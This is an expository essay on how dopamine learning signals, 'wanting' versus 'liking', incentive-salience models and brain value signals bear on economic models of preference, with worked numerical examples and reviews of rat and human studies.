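In the standard model, every dopamine neuron sends roughly the same signal, and each situation has one value, the average future reward. Suppose an option pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The standard learner values it at 5, the same as an option that always pays 5. Now suppose one learner changes its estimate, V, three times as much after a good surprise as after an equally large bad one, and another does the opposite. The first learner settles at 7.5, where 3 × (10 − V) = V, and the second at 2.5. Both value the sure payment at 5. Together, the estimates of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 show that the first option is a gamble.

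Researchers call this distributional learning, because a population of such learners can represent the whole range of possible rewards. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises evidence that dopamine neurons differ in how large a reward must be before their response changes from negative to positive, and in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. These two differences are related, and researchers can reconstruct the spread of rewards from the neurons' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in monkeys' cortex. But differences between dopamine signals may not always serve this purpose. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* found signals in one part of the striatum that looked pessimistic, and left open whether they were related to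 distributional learning.

A spread of predictions is worth adding to a model of choices involving risk. Suppose a woman turns down the gamble in favour of a sure 4. She may have a preference against risk, or she may have mistakenly valued the gamble at only 2.5 because she learned more from losses than from wins. Telling her the odds could help to separate these explanations, because correcting her estimate would make the gamble more attractive only if the estimate was the problem.

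Dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how much they discount later rewards, as *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* reports from mice. This could help explain why people change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Suppose half of a person's valuation uses a discount factor γ of 0.9 and half uses 0.5. A reward of 10 after one step is worth 7.0 to her and a reward of 12 after two steps is worth 6.4, so she prefers the smaller reward. If the same rewards are five and six steps away, they are worth 3.1 and 3.3, so she prefers the larger one. Neither half alone would reverse its ranking. Since small errors in an assumed discount rate can reverse an inferred preference, a modeller should at least check whether two rates fit better than one.

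A further difference concerns the kind of reward. Schultz and colleagues found that the neurons responded similarly to juice and apple, and warned that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. *Reward Bases* offers preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons respond more to one kind of reward than another, and proposes that the brain stores a separate value for each kind:

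value of an action = hunger × its food value + thirst × its water value

In this model, a rat that has eaten its fill has a hunger of 0, so the value of a lever that produces food drops to 0 at once, without any planning. The rat would therefore pass an outcome-devaluation test in which researchers let it eat its fill beforehand, but fail one in which they poisoned the cheese, because poison in one food doesn't change the lever's stored food value. If the model is right, poisoning is a better test for planning than overfeeding, and a modeller should include current needs as a variable in either case.

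### A teaching signal without value

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that seems to train actions regardless of reward. Mice heard a mix of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but did not respond to the sound or to rewards larger or smaller than expected.

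The researchers argue that this signal is an action prediction error:

error = 1 − predicted probability of the action taken

If a mouse has a 20% predicted probability of going left after a low sound and does so, the error is 0.8. Once practice raises the probability to 95%, the error is 0.05. The signal fell in this way as the mice learned, and changes in their movements did not explain the fall. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal for the same movement grew again. The formula has the same form as the 1 − H in the rule for habits that store no values, so the experiment provides a possible mechanism for a process that psychologists had inferred from repeated behaviour.

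Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the signal trains behaviour by artificially triggering dopamine release as mice chose a side. This did not affect the choice in progress, but over the session the mice became more likely to choose that side. Triggering the release when the mice learned the outcome had no such effect.

In simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it repeated its early guesses. A learner with both this signal and reward prediction errors did better than one with reward prediction errors alone. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect on the mice early in training, but increasingly disrupted their choices once the mice were correct more than about 65% of the time. This suggests that reward guides an action at first and repetition later sustains it.

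The recordings came from only six to ten mice, and other laboratories have found dopamine responses to threats in the same region. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw these responses and suggest that separate groups of neurons may be responsible. Still, the results add to the evidence from human behaviour that models of preferences should include a term for repetition.

### Why a training signal is not a record of wants

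Even the standard prediction error is a poor guide to what an animal wants. After training, the monkey still reaches for the lever as soon as the light comes on, but its dopamine neurons don't respond to the juice it expects. Using their firing to measure desire would wrongly suggest that the monkey had lost interest in juice. To infer a reward's worth from a prediction error, an observer also needs to know what the animal predicted.

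An animal can also learn from a signal that it doesn't try to obtain. Greenstreet and colleagues let mice move freely and triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum when a mouse was in a particular place. The mice neither sought out the place nor avoided it, even though the same stimulation had trained them to repeat a choice.

Drugs raise a further problem, because they can change the teaching signal itself. Schultz and colleagues note that cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects on other neurons. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 1 but also adds 1 to the prediction error every time someone takes it. Learning stops when the total error is zero:

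1 + 1 − V = 0, so V = 2

The stored value ends up twice as high as the reward. An observer who could read this value from the person's brain could predict that she will choose the drug over something worth 1.5. But the observer would still have to decide whether the extra 1 is part of what she wants or the result of interference with her learning. Knowing how the drug produced the extra 1 makes interference more plausible only if we assume that a want shouldn't depend on a chemical that directly changes the error signal.

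## Can people want what they do not like?

Experiments show fairly clearly that rats can be drawn more strongly to a reward without enjoying it more. The evidence that people can too is weaker, mainly because it is hard to measure a person's desire for something separately from their enjoyment of it. If desire can also increase without enjoyment in people, a smoker who hardly enjoys a cigarette may not have expected much pleasure from it.

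### How researchers measure "wanting" and "liking"

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull of a reward or its cue "wanting", or incentive salience, and the pleasure reaction to receiving the reward "liking". "Wanting" in this sense needs no goal or belief. A smoker can want to quit, in the ordinary sense, while a lighter makes her "want" a cigarette. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as a third, separate component.

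Researchers measure "liking" in rats from their faces. A rat tasting sugar water sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while one tasting something disgusting gapes and shakes its head. Researchers film these reactions and count them in slow motion.

Researchers measure "wanting" by how readily an animal approaches a reward or its cue, or how hard it works for the reward. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) reports that approach varied a great deal among 1,878 rats. When a lever appears just before food arrives, some rats go to the lever and nibble it, while others go straight to the food dish.

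The usual work-based test trains the work and the cue separately. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and in other sessions it gets free food while a tone plays. Researchers then let it press the lever without giving it food, and count the presses with the tone on and off. The rat never heard the tone while pressing during training, so the tone can't be triggering a habit of pressing.

*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) describes how Cindy Wyvell and Berridge used this test. They injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine's effects, into rats' nucleus accumbens. These rats pressed more during the tone than rats injected with salt water, but their facial reactions to sugar were no different. The extra pressing also stopped when the tone did, so the drug had not simply made them more active.

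Removing dopamine has the opposite effect. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats starve unless fed, but they still react to sugar in their mouths with normal signs of "liking". Together, the two experiments show that "wanting" can go up or down while "liking" stays the same.

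The salt experiments show that facial reactions can reveal large changes in how a rat responds to a taste, so the measure is sensitive enough to pick up a large effect of amphetamine. But these reactions don't prove that the rat consciously feels pleasure.

### Rats that suddenly approach a cue for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge (Mike Robinson, not Terry) trained 12 rats with three levers. Soon after one lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

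After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it were short of sodium. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so they had not become more interested in levers in general.

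The rats didn't taste the salt solution again until later that day, when they showed about 40 times as many signs of "liking" as before. Several days later, when their sodium levels had returned to normal, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the solution again in the meantime.

A single stored value can't predict this. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −1.3 after training. That value is unchanged when the lever first reappears, so the rat should avoid it. If the lever keeps appearing without salt, the prediction error each time is 0 minus the stored value. With α at 0.5, the value goes from −1.3 to −0.65 and then to about −0.33. It approaches zero but never becomes positive. A learner that treated salt hunger as a new situation would start from zero and should ignore the lever.

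Planning from memory fails too, because all the rat's memories of this taste are unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the lever must remind the rat of the salt itself rather than how bad it tasted, and that the state of the rat's body then determines what salt is worth now. They call this a model-based form of Pavlovian evaluation. It need not involve much thought, because rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, can also revalue what they have learned about salt when they become salt-hungry.

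Storing separate values for different rewards, as *Reward Bases* does for food and water, might also explain the result. Suppose a rat stored how much salt follows the lever and multiplied that amount by its need for salt, which could be negative when the rat has plenty and positive when it has too little. The lever would then become attractive as soon as the rat ran short of salt. The experiment therefore rules out a single stored number for how good or bad past outcomes were, but not every model that stores numbers.

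Rats don't always make this kind of adjustment. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, compares the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Their rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats while they were thirsty, with the lever and chain no longer delivering anything. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

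The essay suggests that the delay before the reward may explain the difference. The salt came as soon as the lever withdrew, after about eight seconds, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Balleine also found that rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever for food but rarely opened the flap to get it, which supports this explanation. On this account, bodily needs immediately change how strongly an animal is drawn to a reward that is about to arrive, but the animal has to learn from experience how those needs affect more distant rewards. Dayan and Berridge also consider whether planning is less certain in an unfamiliar bodily state, which would let old habits control the animal's behaviour until it has tasted the reward again.

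The salt experiment separates "wanting" from past learning but not from present "liking", because salt hunger increased "liking" too. Most of the rats showed signs of "liking" when they saw the lever. We still have to rely on the amphetamine experiments for evidence that "wanting" can increase alone.

### A gain on learned value

The idea that bodily needs change the pull of cues is older than these experiments. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that cues for food attract us more when we are hungry, just as food itself tastes better. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. They multiply a remembered reward, r, by a gain, κ (the Greek letter kappa), that depends on the animal's current state:

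pull of a cue = κ × r + γ · V(next)

Here γ and V mean the same as in the prediction-error formula. κ is always positive. It is 1 if the animal is in the same state as during training, above 1 if its appetite has grown, and below 1 if its appetite has shrunk. When κ is 1, the pull equals the learned value.

This form can make a cue more or less attractive, but it can't make a repulsive cue attractive, because multiplying a negative number by a positive one gives a negative number. For reversals, Zhang and colleagues use an additive form:

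pull of a cue = r + log κ + γ · V(next)

The table uses natural logarithms and values from their simulations. The last term is zero, on the assumption that nothing of value follows the reward.

| Cue | Remembered reward | κ | Multiplicative form | Additive form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, stronger appetite | 1.3 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Sugar, weaker appetite | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.26 | −0.3 |
| Salt, same state as in training | −1.3 | 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
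| Salt, salt-hungry | −1.3 | 5 | −6.5 | 0.3 |

The multiplicative form predicts that a salt-hungry rat will avoid the salt lever even more than before. Only the additive form predicts approach.

A modeller could instead let κ become negative, but that would also reverse the order of similar rewards. Suppose three salt solutions are worth −0.5, −1 and −1.5 to a rat. Multiplying by −1 gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the worst solution becomes the best. Adding log 5 (about 1.6) instead gives 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1, which keeps the original order. Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping the order is more realistic, because the best of a group of rewards often remains the best when the whole group becomes good or bad.

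They also tested the multiplicative form with drugs. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. No reward arrives with the first cue, so κ has nothing to multiply there, and the cue's pull stays at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The pull of the second cue is κ × 1, so a drug that raises κ to 2 doubles it. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a brain area that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Amphetamine, and lasting changes from earlier heavy doses of it, shifted the neurons' response from the first cue towards the second. This happened the first time the rats met the cues in the new state, before they could learn from sugar in that state.

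The shift fits the model, but the starting point fits less well. Without the drug, κ is 1, and the formula gives the second cue slightly more pull than the first (1 against 0.9). Yet the neurons normally responded most to the first cue, as they would if they signalled prediction error. They may carry a mixture of signals, in which case their activity isn't a direct measure of "wanting".

The model has other weaknesses. A modeller has to know whether a cue's value will change sign before choosing between the two forms, so it is hard to predict a reversal. κ also has to differ between kinds of reward. If it were 5 for every cue in the salt experiment, the additive form would make the sugar lever and the meaningless third lever more attractive too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future models still need to explain how a bodily state picks out the right cues. Dayan and Berridge, one of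 whom helped to design the model, accept that it describes the change in value without explaining how an animal computes that change.

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, propose giving each reward several attributes. *Modeling incentive salience in Pavlovian learning more parsimoniously* (2022) argues that multiplication is then enough. Suppose the harsh taste of the salt solution is worth −2 and its sodium is worth 0.7, for a total of −1.3. If salt hunger multiplies only the sodium's value by 5, the total becomes −2 + 3.5 = 1.5, so the cue becomes attractive without changing the formula.

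Another approach starts from what the body needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state to an ordinary learning model. In a simple version:

reward = distance from the ideal before − distance from the ideal after

If the ideal sodium level is 100 and a squirt of salt adds 10, then a rat already at 100 gets a reward of 0 − 10 = −10. A rat at 85 gets 15 − 5 = 10. The reward changes sign without a separate rule for reversals. But this explains the rat's first approach to the lever only if the rat can predict salt from the lever and calculate its effect on the body before tasting it.

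All these models can leave open which brain chemical changes the pull of a cue, which is useful because dopamine's role in salt hunger is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although shutting down the area reduced their motivation to get it. However, dopamine neurons responded differently to salt when the animals were short of it. So κ may depend on dopamine for amphetamine but on something else for salt.

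### The evidence from people

People can work for a reward without being able to say what it is. In 2007 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues asked people to squeeze a handgrip for money and very briefly showed them the coin at stake, either a pound or a penny. People squeezed harder for the pound even when they couldn't say which coin they had seen. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman and colleagues, including Berridge, showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice, then offered them a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after the happy faces, but reported no change in how they felt.

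These results suggest that "wanting" can increase without people noticing the cause. They are much weaker evidence that people can "want" something they do not like. Everyone in the handgrip experiment presumably liked a pound better than a penny. The drinkers reported how they felt after seeing the faces, but their reports could easily have missed a small change in pleasure.

Drug studies come closer to the smoker's case. In 1991 R. J. Lamb and colleagues let five men who had been addicted to opioids work for injections. The men generally worked for a low dose of morphine even though their reports of how it felt did not distinguish it from a placebo, and they did not keep working for the placebo. We would expect this if the drug affected "wanting" directly. But the sample was very small, and the dose may have produced a faint pleasure or relief that the questionnaires missed.

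Brain stimulation has produced more dramatic cases that are harder to interpret. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient who could stimulate his own brain through an electrode. The patient pressed the button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected it. He reported intense pleasure, and Heath believed him. Berridge has since suggested that the electrode may mainly have caused "wanting", including a desire to press again. The pressing fits both explanations, and one patient's recorded remarks aren't enough to choose between them.

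Linnet finds support for the distinction in gambling. In one study, 15 people with a gambling disorder showed more activity in the ventral striatum and part of the frontal cortex than 16 others when they expected to win, but no difference when they learned the result. In another, the ventral striatum responded less to winning in 12 gamblers than in 12 others. Linnet interprets this as increased "wanting" and reduced "liking". But a weaker signal in the striatum isn't a measure of reduced pleasure. Gamblers who expect to win should show a smaller prediction error when they do, however much they enjoy it.

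The largest imaging study here, *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* (Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues, 2022), combined 22 experiments in which people saw a cue for a reward, usually money or points, with 16 in which hungry people saw, smelled or tasted food. The reward cues consistently activated the midbrain area where many dopamine neurons are, along with the striatum and the pallidum. Food consistently activated the middle of the insula, an area involved in sensing the state of the body. This supports a distinction between being drawn to a cue and being short of something, but it doesn't test whether "wanting" can occur without "liking", because the researchers did not compare responses to the cues with pleasure at receiving the reward.

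Some findings about dopamine are also difficult for the theory to explain. Berridge and Robinson propose that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to drugs and their cues, so that "wanting" grows while "liking" stays the same or falls. However, as they acknowledge, some studies have found that cocaine users who have stopped taking the drug release less dopamine than other people. They also have fewer of one kind of dopamine receptor. Defenders of the theory can reply that the extra response may appear only when users encounter a drug cue, but researchers then need to measure it with cues present.

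Critics also question whether ordinary measures can separate wanting from liking in people. The psychologist Remco Havermans argued in 2011 that studies of food often fail to do so. Someone who says how much she wants chocolate may be reporting how much she expects to enjoy it, and her rating of how pleasant it looks may reflect how much she wants it. The same problem affects research on newer treatments. In a 2025 trial of 48 people with alcohol use disorder, Christian Hendershot and colleagues found that low doses of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, reduced both craving and the amount people drank in a laboratory test. The drug could have done this by weakening the desire for alcohol or by making drinking less pleasant.

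A more basic challenge is that a cue's pull might just be its learned value. Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Montague (2003) took this view, proposing that dopamine both teaches the brain a cue's value and makes the animal act on it. The smoker would then "want" a cigarette she no longer enjoys because her recent disappointments haven't yet fully lowered the lighter's stored value. This may well explain some smoking, but it can't explain why amphetamine strengthens a cue's pull before the animal has had a chance to learn anything new.

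### Cues in an economic model of addiction

Economists have mostly treated a choice as evidence that the person expected to be better off. In 2004 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a model of addiction that drops this assumption for some choices. In their model, a person is in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode she weighs all the consequences, including the chance that she will lose control later. In the hot mode, which cues can trigger, she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Past use and spending time around cues both make the hot mode more likely.

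Suppose the smoker can spend the evening in a bar with friends who smoke, which is worth 3 to her, or at home, which is worth 2. Smoking costs her 4 overall, so she never smokes in the cold mode. The chance of entering the hot mode is 0.6 in the bar and 0.1 at home:

bar: 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6

home: 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

She stays at home. If she avoids smoking for long enough that her chance of smoking falls to 0.2 at the bar and 0 at home, the bar is worth 2.2 and home is worth 2, so she goes out again. She may still smoke there one evening in five, although she never thinks smoking is worthwhile.

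The softmax formula would again mislead an observer who saw her only in the bar during the first period, when she would smoke on 60% of evenings. The observer would infer that smoking is worth more to her than not smoking, when it is actually worth 4 less to her.

Bernheim and Rangel used brain research to defend this structure, arguing that addictive drugs interfere with the system the brain uses to forecast pleasure, and that this makes cue-triggered use a mistake. Berridge and Robinson's theory supports a similar model for a different reason. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision utility, the brain, and pursuit of hedonic goals*, use the term "decision utility" for the weight a reward has at the moment of choice. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from predicted utility, which is how good the smoker expects the reward to be, and experienced utility, which is how good it is when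 she gets it. If "wanting" raises only decision utility, she can reach for a cigarette even though she correctly expects little pleasure.

Behaviour alone could have suggested much of this. Smokers relapse when they see cigarettes, and some throw away their lighters or avoid certain friends. Someone who simply liked smoking would have no reason to take such precautions. By 1968, psychologists had also found, without recording anything from the brain, that salt-hungry rats would press a lever they had learned to associate with salt.

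But other models can explain the same behaviour. In 2001 David Laibson proposed that cues make consumption more rewarding, so that a cigarette is worth more to the smoker when she sees a lighter. She might still avoid lighters because seeing one makes it more unpleasant to resist a cigarette. A researcher could try to tell the two models apart by raising the price of cigarettes after a cue has appeared. In Laibson's model a high enough price should stop her, but in Bernheim and Rangel's the hot mode makes her smoke anyway. But a very strong taste for cigarettes would be hard to tell from a hot mode at any price she could afford.

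Her reports could help to separate a bad forecast from a pull that doesn't depend on forecasts. A researcher could ask her, just before she lights up, how much she expects to enjoy the cigarette, and afterwards how much she did. If she expects 8 out of 10 and gets 3, the cue may have distorted her forecast. If she expects 3, gets 3 and still lights up the next evening, despite wanting to quit, her forecast was right and something else is drawing her to the cigarette. That could be "wanting", a habit or a need to relieve withdrawal, so the researcher would also have to vary the cue and how long she had gone without nicotine.

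## What do brain measurements add to choices and reports?

Brain measurements have so far added little to what a person's choices and reports show about her preferences. They have been more useful for deciding between models that predict the same choices, and a few studies have used the brain responses of small groups to forecast how a market would behave. Some economists argue that brain data could never confirm or refute a theory of preferences. This is true of theories that make claims only about choices, but a functional model also makes claims about what happens in a person's mind before she chooses.

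### The argument for "mindless economics"

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, is the best-known argument against using brain data in economics. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had argued that economics needs evidence from the brain. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer regard it as normal to take ideas from psychology or to run experiments that challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour. They object, however, to rejecting a model on evidence from neuroscience.

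Slides for the talk *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* contrast two accounts of risk aversion. Camerer and his colleagues trace much of it to fear, and fear largely to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Economists call a person risk-averse if each extra pound adds less to her utility than the one before. Suppose £0 has a utility of 0 for her, £50 has a utility of 7 and £100 has a utility of 10. She will take a sure £50 over an even chance of £100 or nothing, because the gamble's average utility is only 5. The economist's claim is about that choice, so a scan showing no activity in her amygdala would not refute it.

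The slides apply similar reasoning to a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare each option with what they expect to end up with, and feel a loss if they give that up. Gul and Pesendorfer present a proof that this theory allows exactly the same choices as a plainer one, in which a person can compare any two options but may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. So if only choices matter, the feeling of loss adds nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin regard the feeling as real, and cite other researchers who think people give it too much weight because they forget how quickly it will pass. Both theories can explain why a woman refuses a good price for a mug. But if she refuses only to avoid a feeling of loss that would pass by the evening, her friend has a reason to encourage her to sell.

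Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, see no reason for economists to use only evidence about choices, since physicists have often found ways to observe things that were once purely theoretical. They also point out that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists study broken pots to find out how people lived. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already uses other evidence, because no choice procedure could reveal everything the theory contains.

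Camerer replies that when several models fit the same choices, brain data can help economists decide between them. The experiments on rats with brain damage are a good example, because they showed that planning and habit are separate processes, which the lever presses of healthy rats could not show.

A 2006 post on the economics blog Econlib argues that evidence about the mind always matters to economics, but evidence about the brain matters only in some cases. For example, economic theory doesn't settle whether people value money directly or only for what it buys. Brain scans that compare reactions to money with reactions to immediate consumption could help answer this.

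Gul and Pesendorfer's argument holds for a utility function that only summarizes choices, but not for the functional model of the smoker, which includes a stored value for the lighter and a planned value for the cigarette. If her mind computed no such quantities, the model would be wrong even if it correctly predicted what she did every evening. So a functional model can leave out neurons, but testing it may still require measuring them.

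### Dispositions or mental states?

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives a different reason for leaving the brain out of a definition of preference. He argues that a preference is a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. You can know to handle a fragile vase with care without knowing what happens inside it when it breaks. Unlike fragility, a preference leads to different behaviour depending on what a person believes. Many different mechanisms can produce the same preference.

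In one of Guala's examples, Tony gets food poisoning after eating pepperoni pizza and then refuses it on three occasions. He refuses first because of a gut reaction, then because he remembers being ill and decides not to risk it, and finally out of habit. Guala says it is correct to describe all three refusals as showing a preference against pepperoni pizza.

This description is useful only while nothing changes. Suppose a doctor tells Tony that a virus, not the pizza, made him ill. If he has been avoiding pizza deliberately, he would probably start eating it again at once, but if he avoids it because of a gut reaction or a habit, he could keep doing so for months. A model with separate terms for planning, automatic reactions and repetition can predict this difference without representing neurons. Guala himself accepts that understanding what produces a disposition usually helps researchers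 model it correctly.

His strongest case for keeping the definition abstract involves a committee. Suppose a buyer compares three cars and always picks the one that wins on more features:

| Pair | Winner | Features on which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | comfort, speed |
| Y and Z | Y | comfort, price |
| Z and X | Z | speed, price |

Suppose a car buyer's preferences run in a circle: she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A hiring committee of three people can end up in the same circle when it compares three candidates by majority vote, even if each member ranks the candidates consistently. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer, but the committee would have to change its voting rules. Brain scans of the members would not explain the committee's circle without those rules. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, similarly argues that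 when many different mechanisms lead to the same pattern of choices, the pattern can explain a choice better than a psychological state would.

Dietrich and List think preferences are mental states, and Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that most philosophers who work on decision theory agree. For Dietrich and List, a state counts as a preference because of its role in directing action, whatever it is made of. In an example they take from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest likes big apples, but out of politeness she takes the medium one when there are three sizes and the small one when only the medium and small ones are left. Her choices fit several explanations, including good manners, a wish for approval and an unusual taste in apples. Dietrich and List argue that only some of these explanations are true, and that asking her could help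 show which.

Their main argument is that scientists should believe in whatever their best theories refer to, and that the best economic theories refer to preferences. But which preferences they should believe in depends heavily on which theory is best. If the best theory of the rat with the poisoned cheese used a single utility function, we would have to accept that the rat has a real preference for poison. A theory with separate stored and planned values doesn't include that preference, but researchers needed evidence beyond ordinary choices to establish that theory.

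Dietrich and List would use brain data to decide between theories, but they don't want to replace beliefs and desires with descriptions of neurons. If you know that a cat comes into the kitchen because it expects food, you can predict that it will go to the living room instead if it smells food there. Predicting this from the cat's neurons would be far too complicated to be practical. Dietrich and List suggest that Gul and Pesendorfer have really made a case for a "brainless economics" rather than a mindless one. The neuroscientist Padoa-Schioppa similarly thinks that neuroscience can contribute to economics only by improving psychological theories, though he thinks no one yet knows whether it will.

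### Value signals in the cortex

The best candidate for a direct measurement of preference is a brain signal that tracks how much someone values what she is considering. Researchers have found such signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the brain. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021) report in *Bridging across functional models* that the signals appear when people choose, when they learn what a cue predicts and when they rate how much they like something. Studies of monkeys have mostly found the signals towards the side of the orbitofrontal cortex, and scans of people have mostly found them nearer the middle, but electrodes in patients with epilepsy have detected them in both places.

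Many researchers think these signals put unlike goods on one scale. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of food, money and trinkets. This overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that:

signal for food = a × value of food

signal for money = b × value of money

The signals overlap if a and b are both positive, but they share a scale only if a equals b. If a were twice b, a snack worth £2 would produce the same signal as £4, and a brain that picked the larger signal would wrongly choose the snack over £3.

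Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher tested for a shared scale in 2011 by asking hungry, thirsty people to choose between gambles for money, food and water. Activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of both money and food, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex clearly did so on a common scale. This is good evidence that the brain computes something like a utility. But a modeller could already infer a common scale from choices, because anyone who chooses between a snack and £3 has compared them.

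The signals are also weak. In Pessiglione and Daunizeau's data, the correlation between value and the total activity of a region was between 0.05 and 0.1, so value accounted for at most 1% of the variation. One reason may be that a scanner measures thousands of neurons together, and many of them become less active as value rises, which offsets the increase in others. In one set of recordings from monkeys, activity increased with value in only 53.8% of neurons. If activity in the rest fell by the same amount per neuron, the total would rise by only 7.6% of what it would if activity increased in all of them.

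Pessiglione and Daunizeau argue that the orbitofrontal cortex constructs values from the features of an option. In their simulated network, some units represent features and others combine them into a value. When they damaged the network, it began to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as happens in patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. The evidence from patients is more important, because it suggests that the region helps to produce consistent preferences and doesn't just reflect them. A modeller can build values from features without modelling the anatomy, for example by giving a cigarette separate values for its taste, the relief it brings and its effect on health.

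Using the signal to correct what a person says or does is harder. During choices, it most often reflects the value of the option she chooses, which is usually also the one she looks at most or already preferred. Researchers also identified the signal by looking for activity that matched ratings or choices. If a researcher calibrates a scanner on the smoker's evening choices and it shows a higher value for smoking than for not smoking, the result only reproduces what her choices implied, including any mistakes in them. Calibrating it on her ratings would bring in the mistakes in her ratings.

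### Predicting choices from people who aren't choosing

Brain data might still be useful when researchers can't observe choices. In 2011 Ifat Levy and colleagues scanned about a dozen people while they looked at goods such as books and DVDs, without choosing anything. Afterwards, outside the scanner, the participants chose between pairs of the same goods. Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex predicted these choices. Accuracy was roughly 80% for goods far apart in a person's ranking, but not much better than guessing for goods close together.

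Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) tried a more demanding version in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*. They scanned 35 people looking at pictures of snacks, then used the brain responses to predict choices involving snacks that they hadn't used to build the model. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also predicted the choices of new groups of people, and concluded that the method was feasible.

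These studies show that the brain responds to the value of things even when there is nothing to choose. To know whether a scan is worth doing, we need to compare its predictions with the best forecast available without one. Suppose someone has consistent preferences among 20 goods, which form 190 possible pairs. From her answers to about 70 well-chosen pairs, we can rank all 20 goods and predict the other 120 choices. Asking her to rate each good would be even quicker.

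In 2007, Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned 26 people who saw a product, then its price, and then decided whether to buy it. Brain activity before the decision predicted purchases with about 60% accuracy. People's own reports about the products and prices predicted purchases much better, and adding the brain data to those reports improved the prediction only slightly.

A weak measure adds little to a better one. Suppose ratings predict 80% of choices between two options correctly and a scan predicts 60%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the ratings are right about 73% of the time, so the best prediction still follows the ratings and the scan only affects how confident we should be in it.

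| Do the scan and the rating agree? | How often | Chance that the rating is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 56% | 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86% |
| No | 44% | 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73% |

Even when the scan disagrees, the rating is more likely to be right. A researcher with both should therefore always follow the rating, and her accuracy stays at 80%. The scan only helps her judge how confident to be. It could improve her accuracy if it were especially accurate when ratings are nearly tied, but Levy and colleagues found that brain activity predicted worst in close comparisons. Response times also indicate how strongly someone prefers an option, and they cost almost nothing to record.

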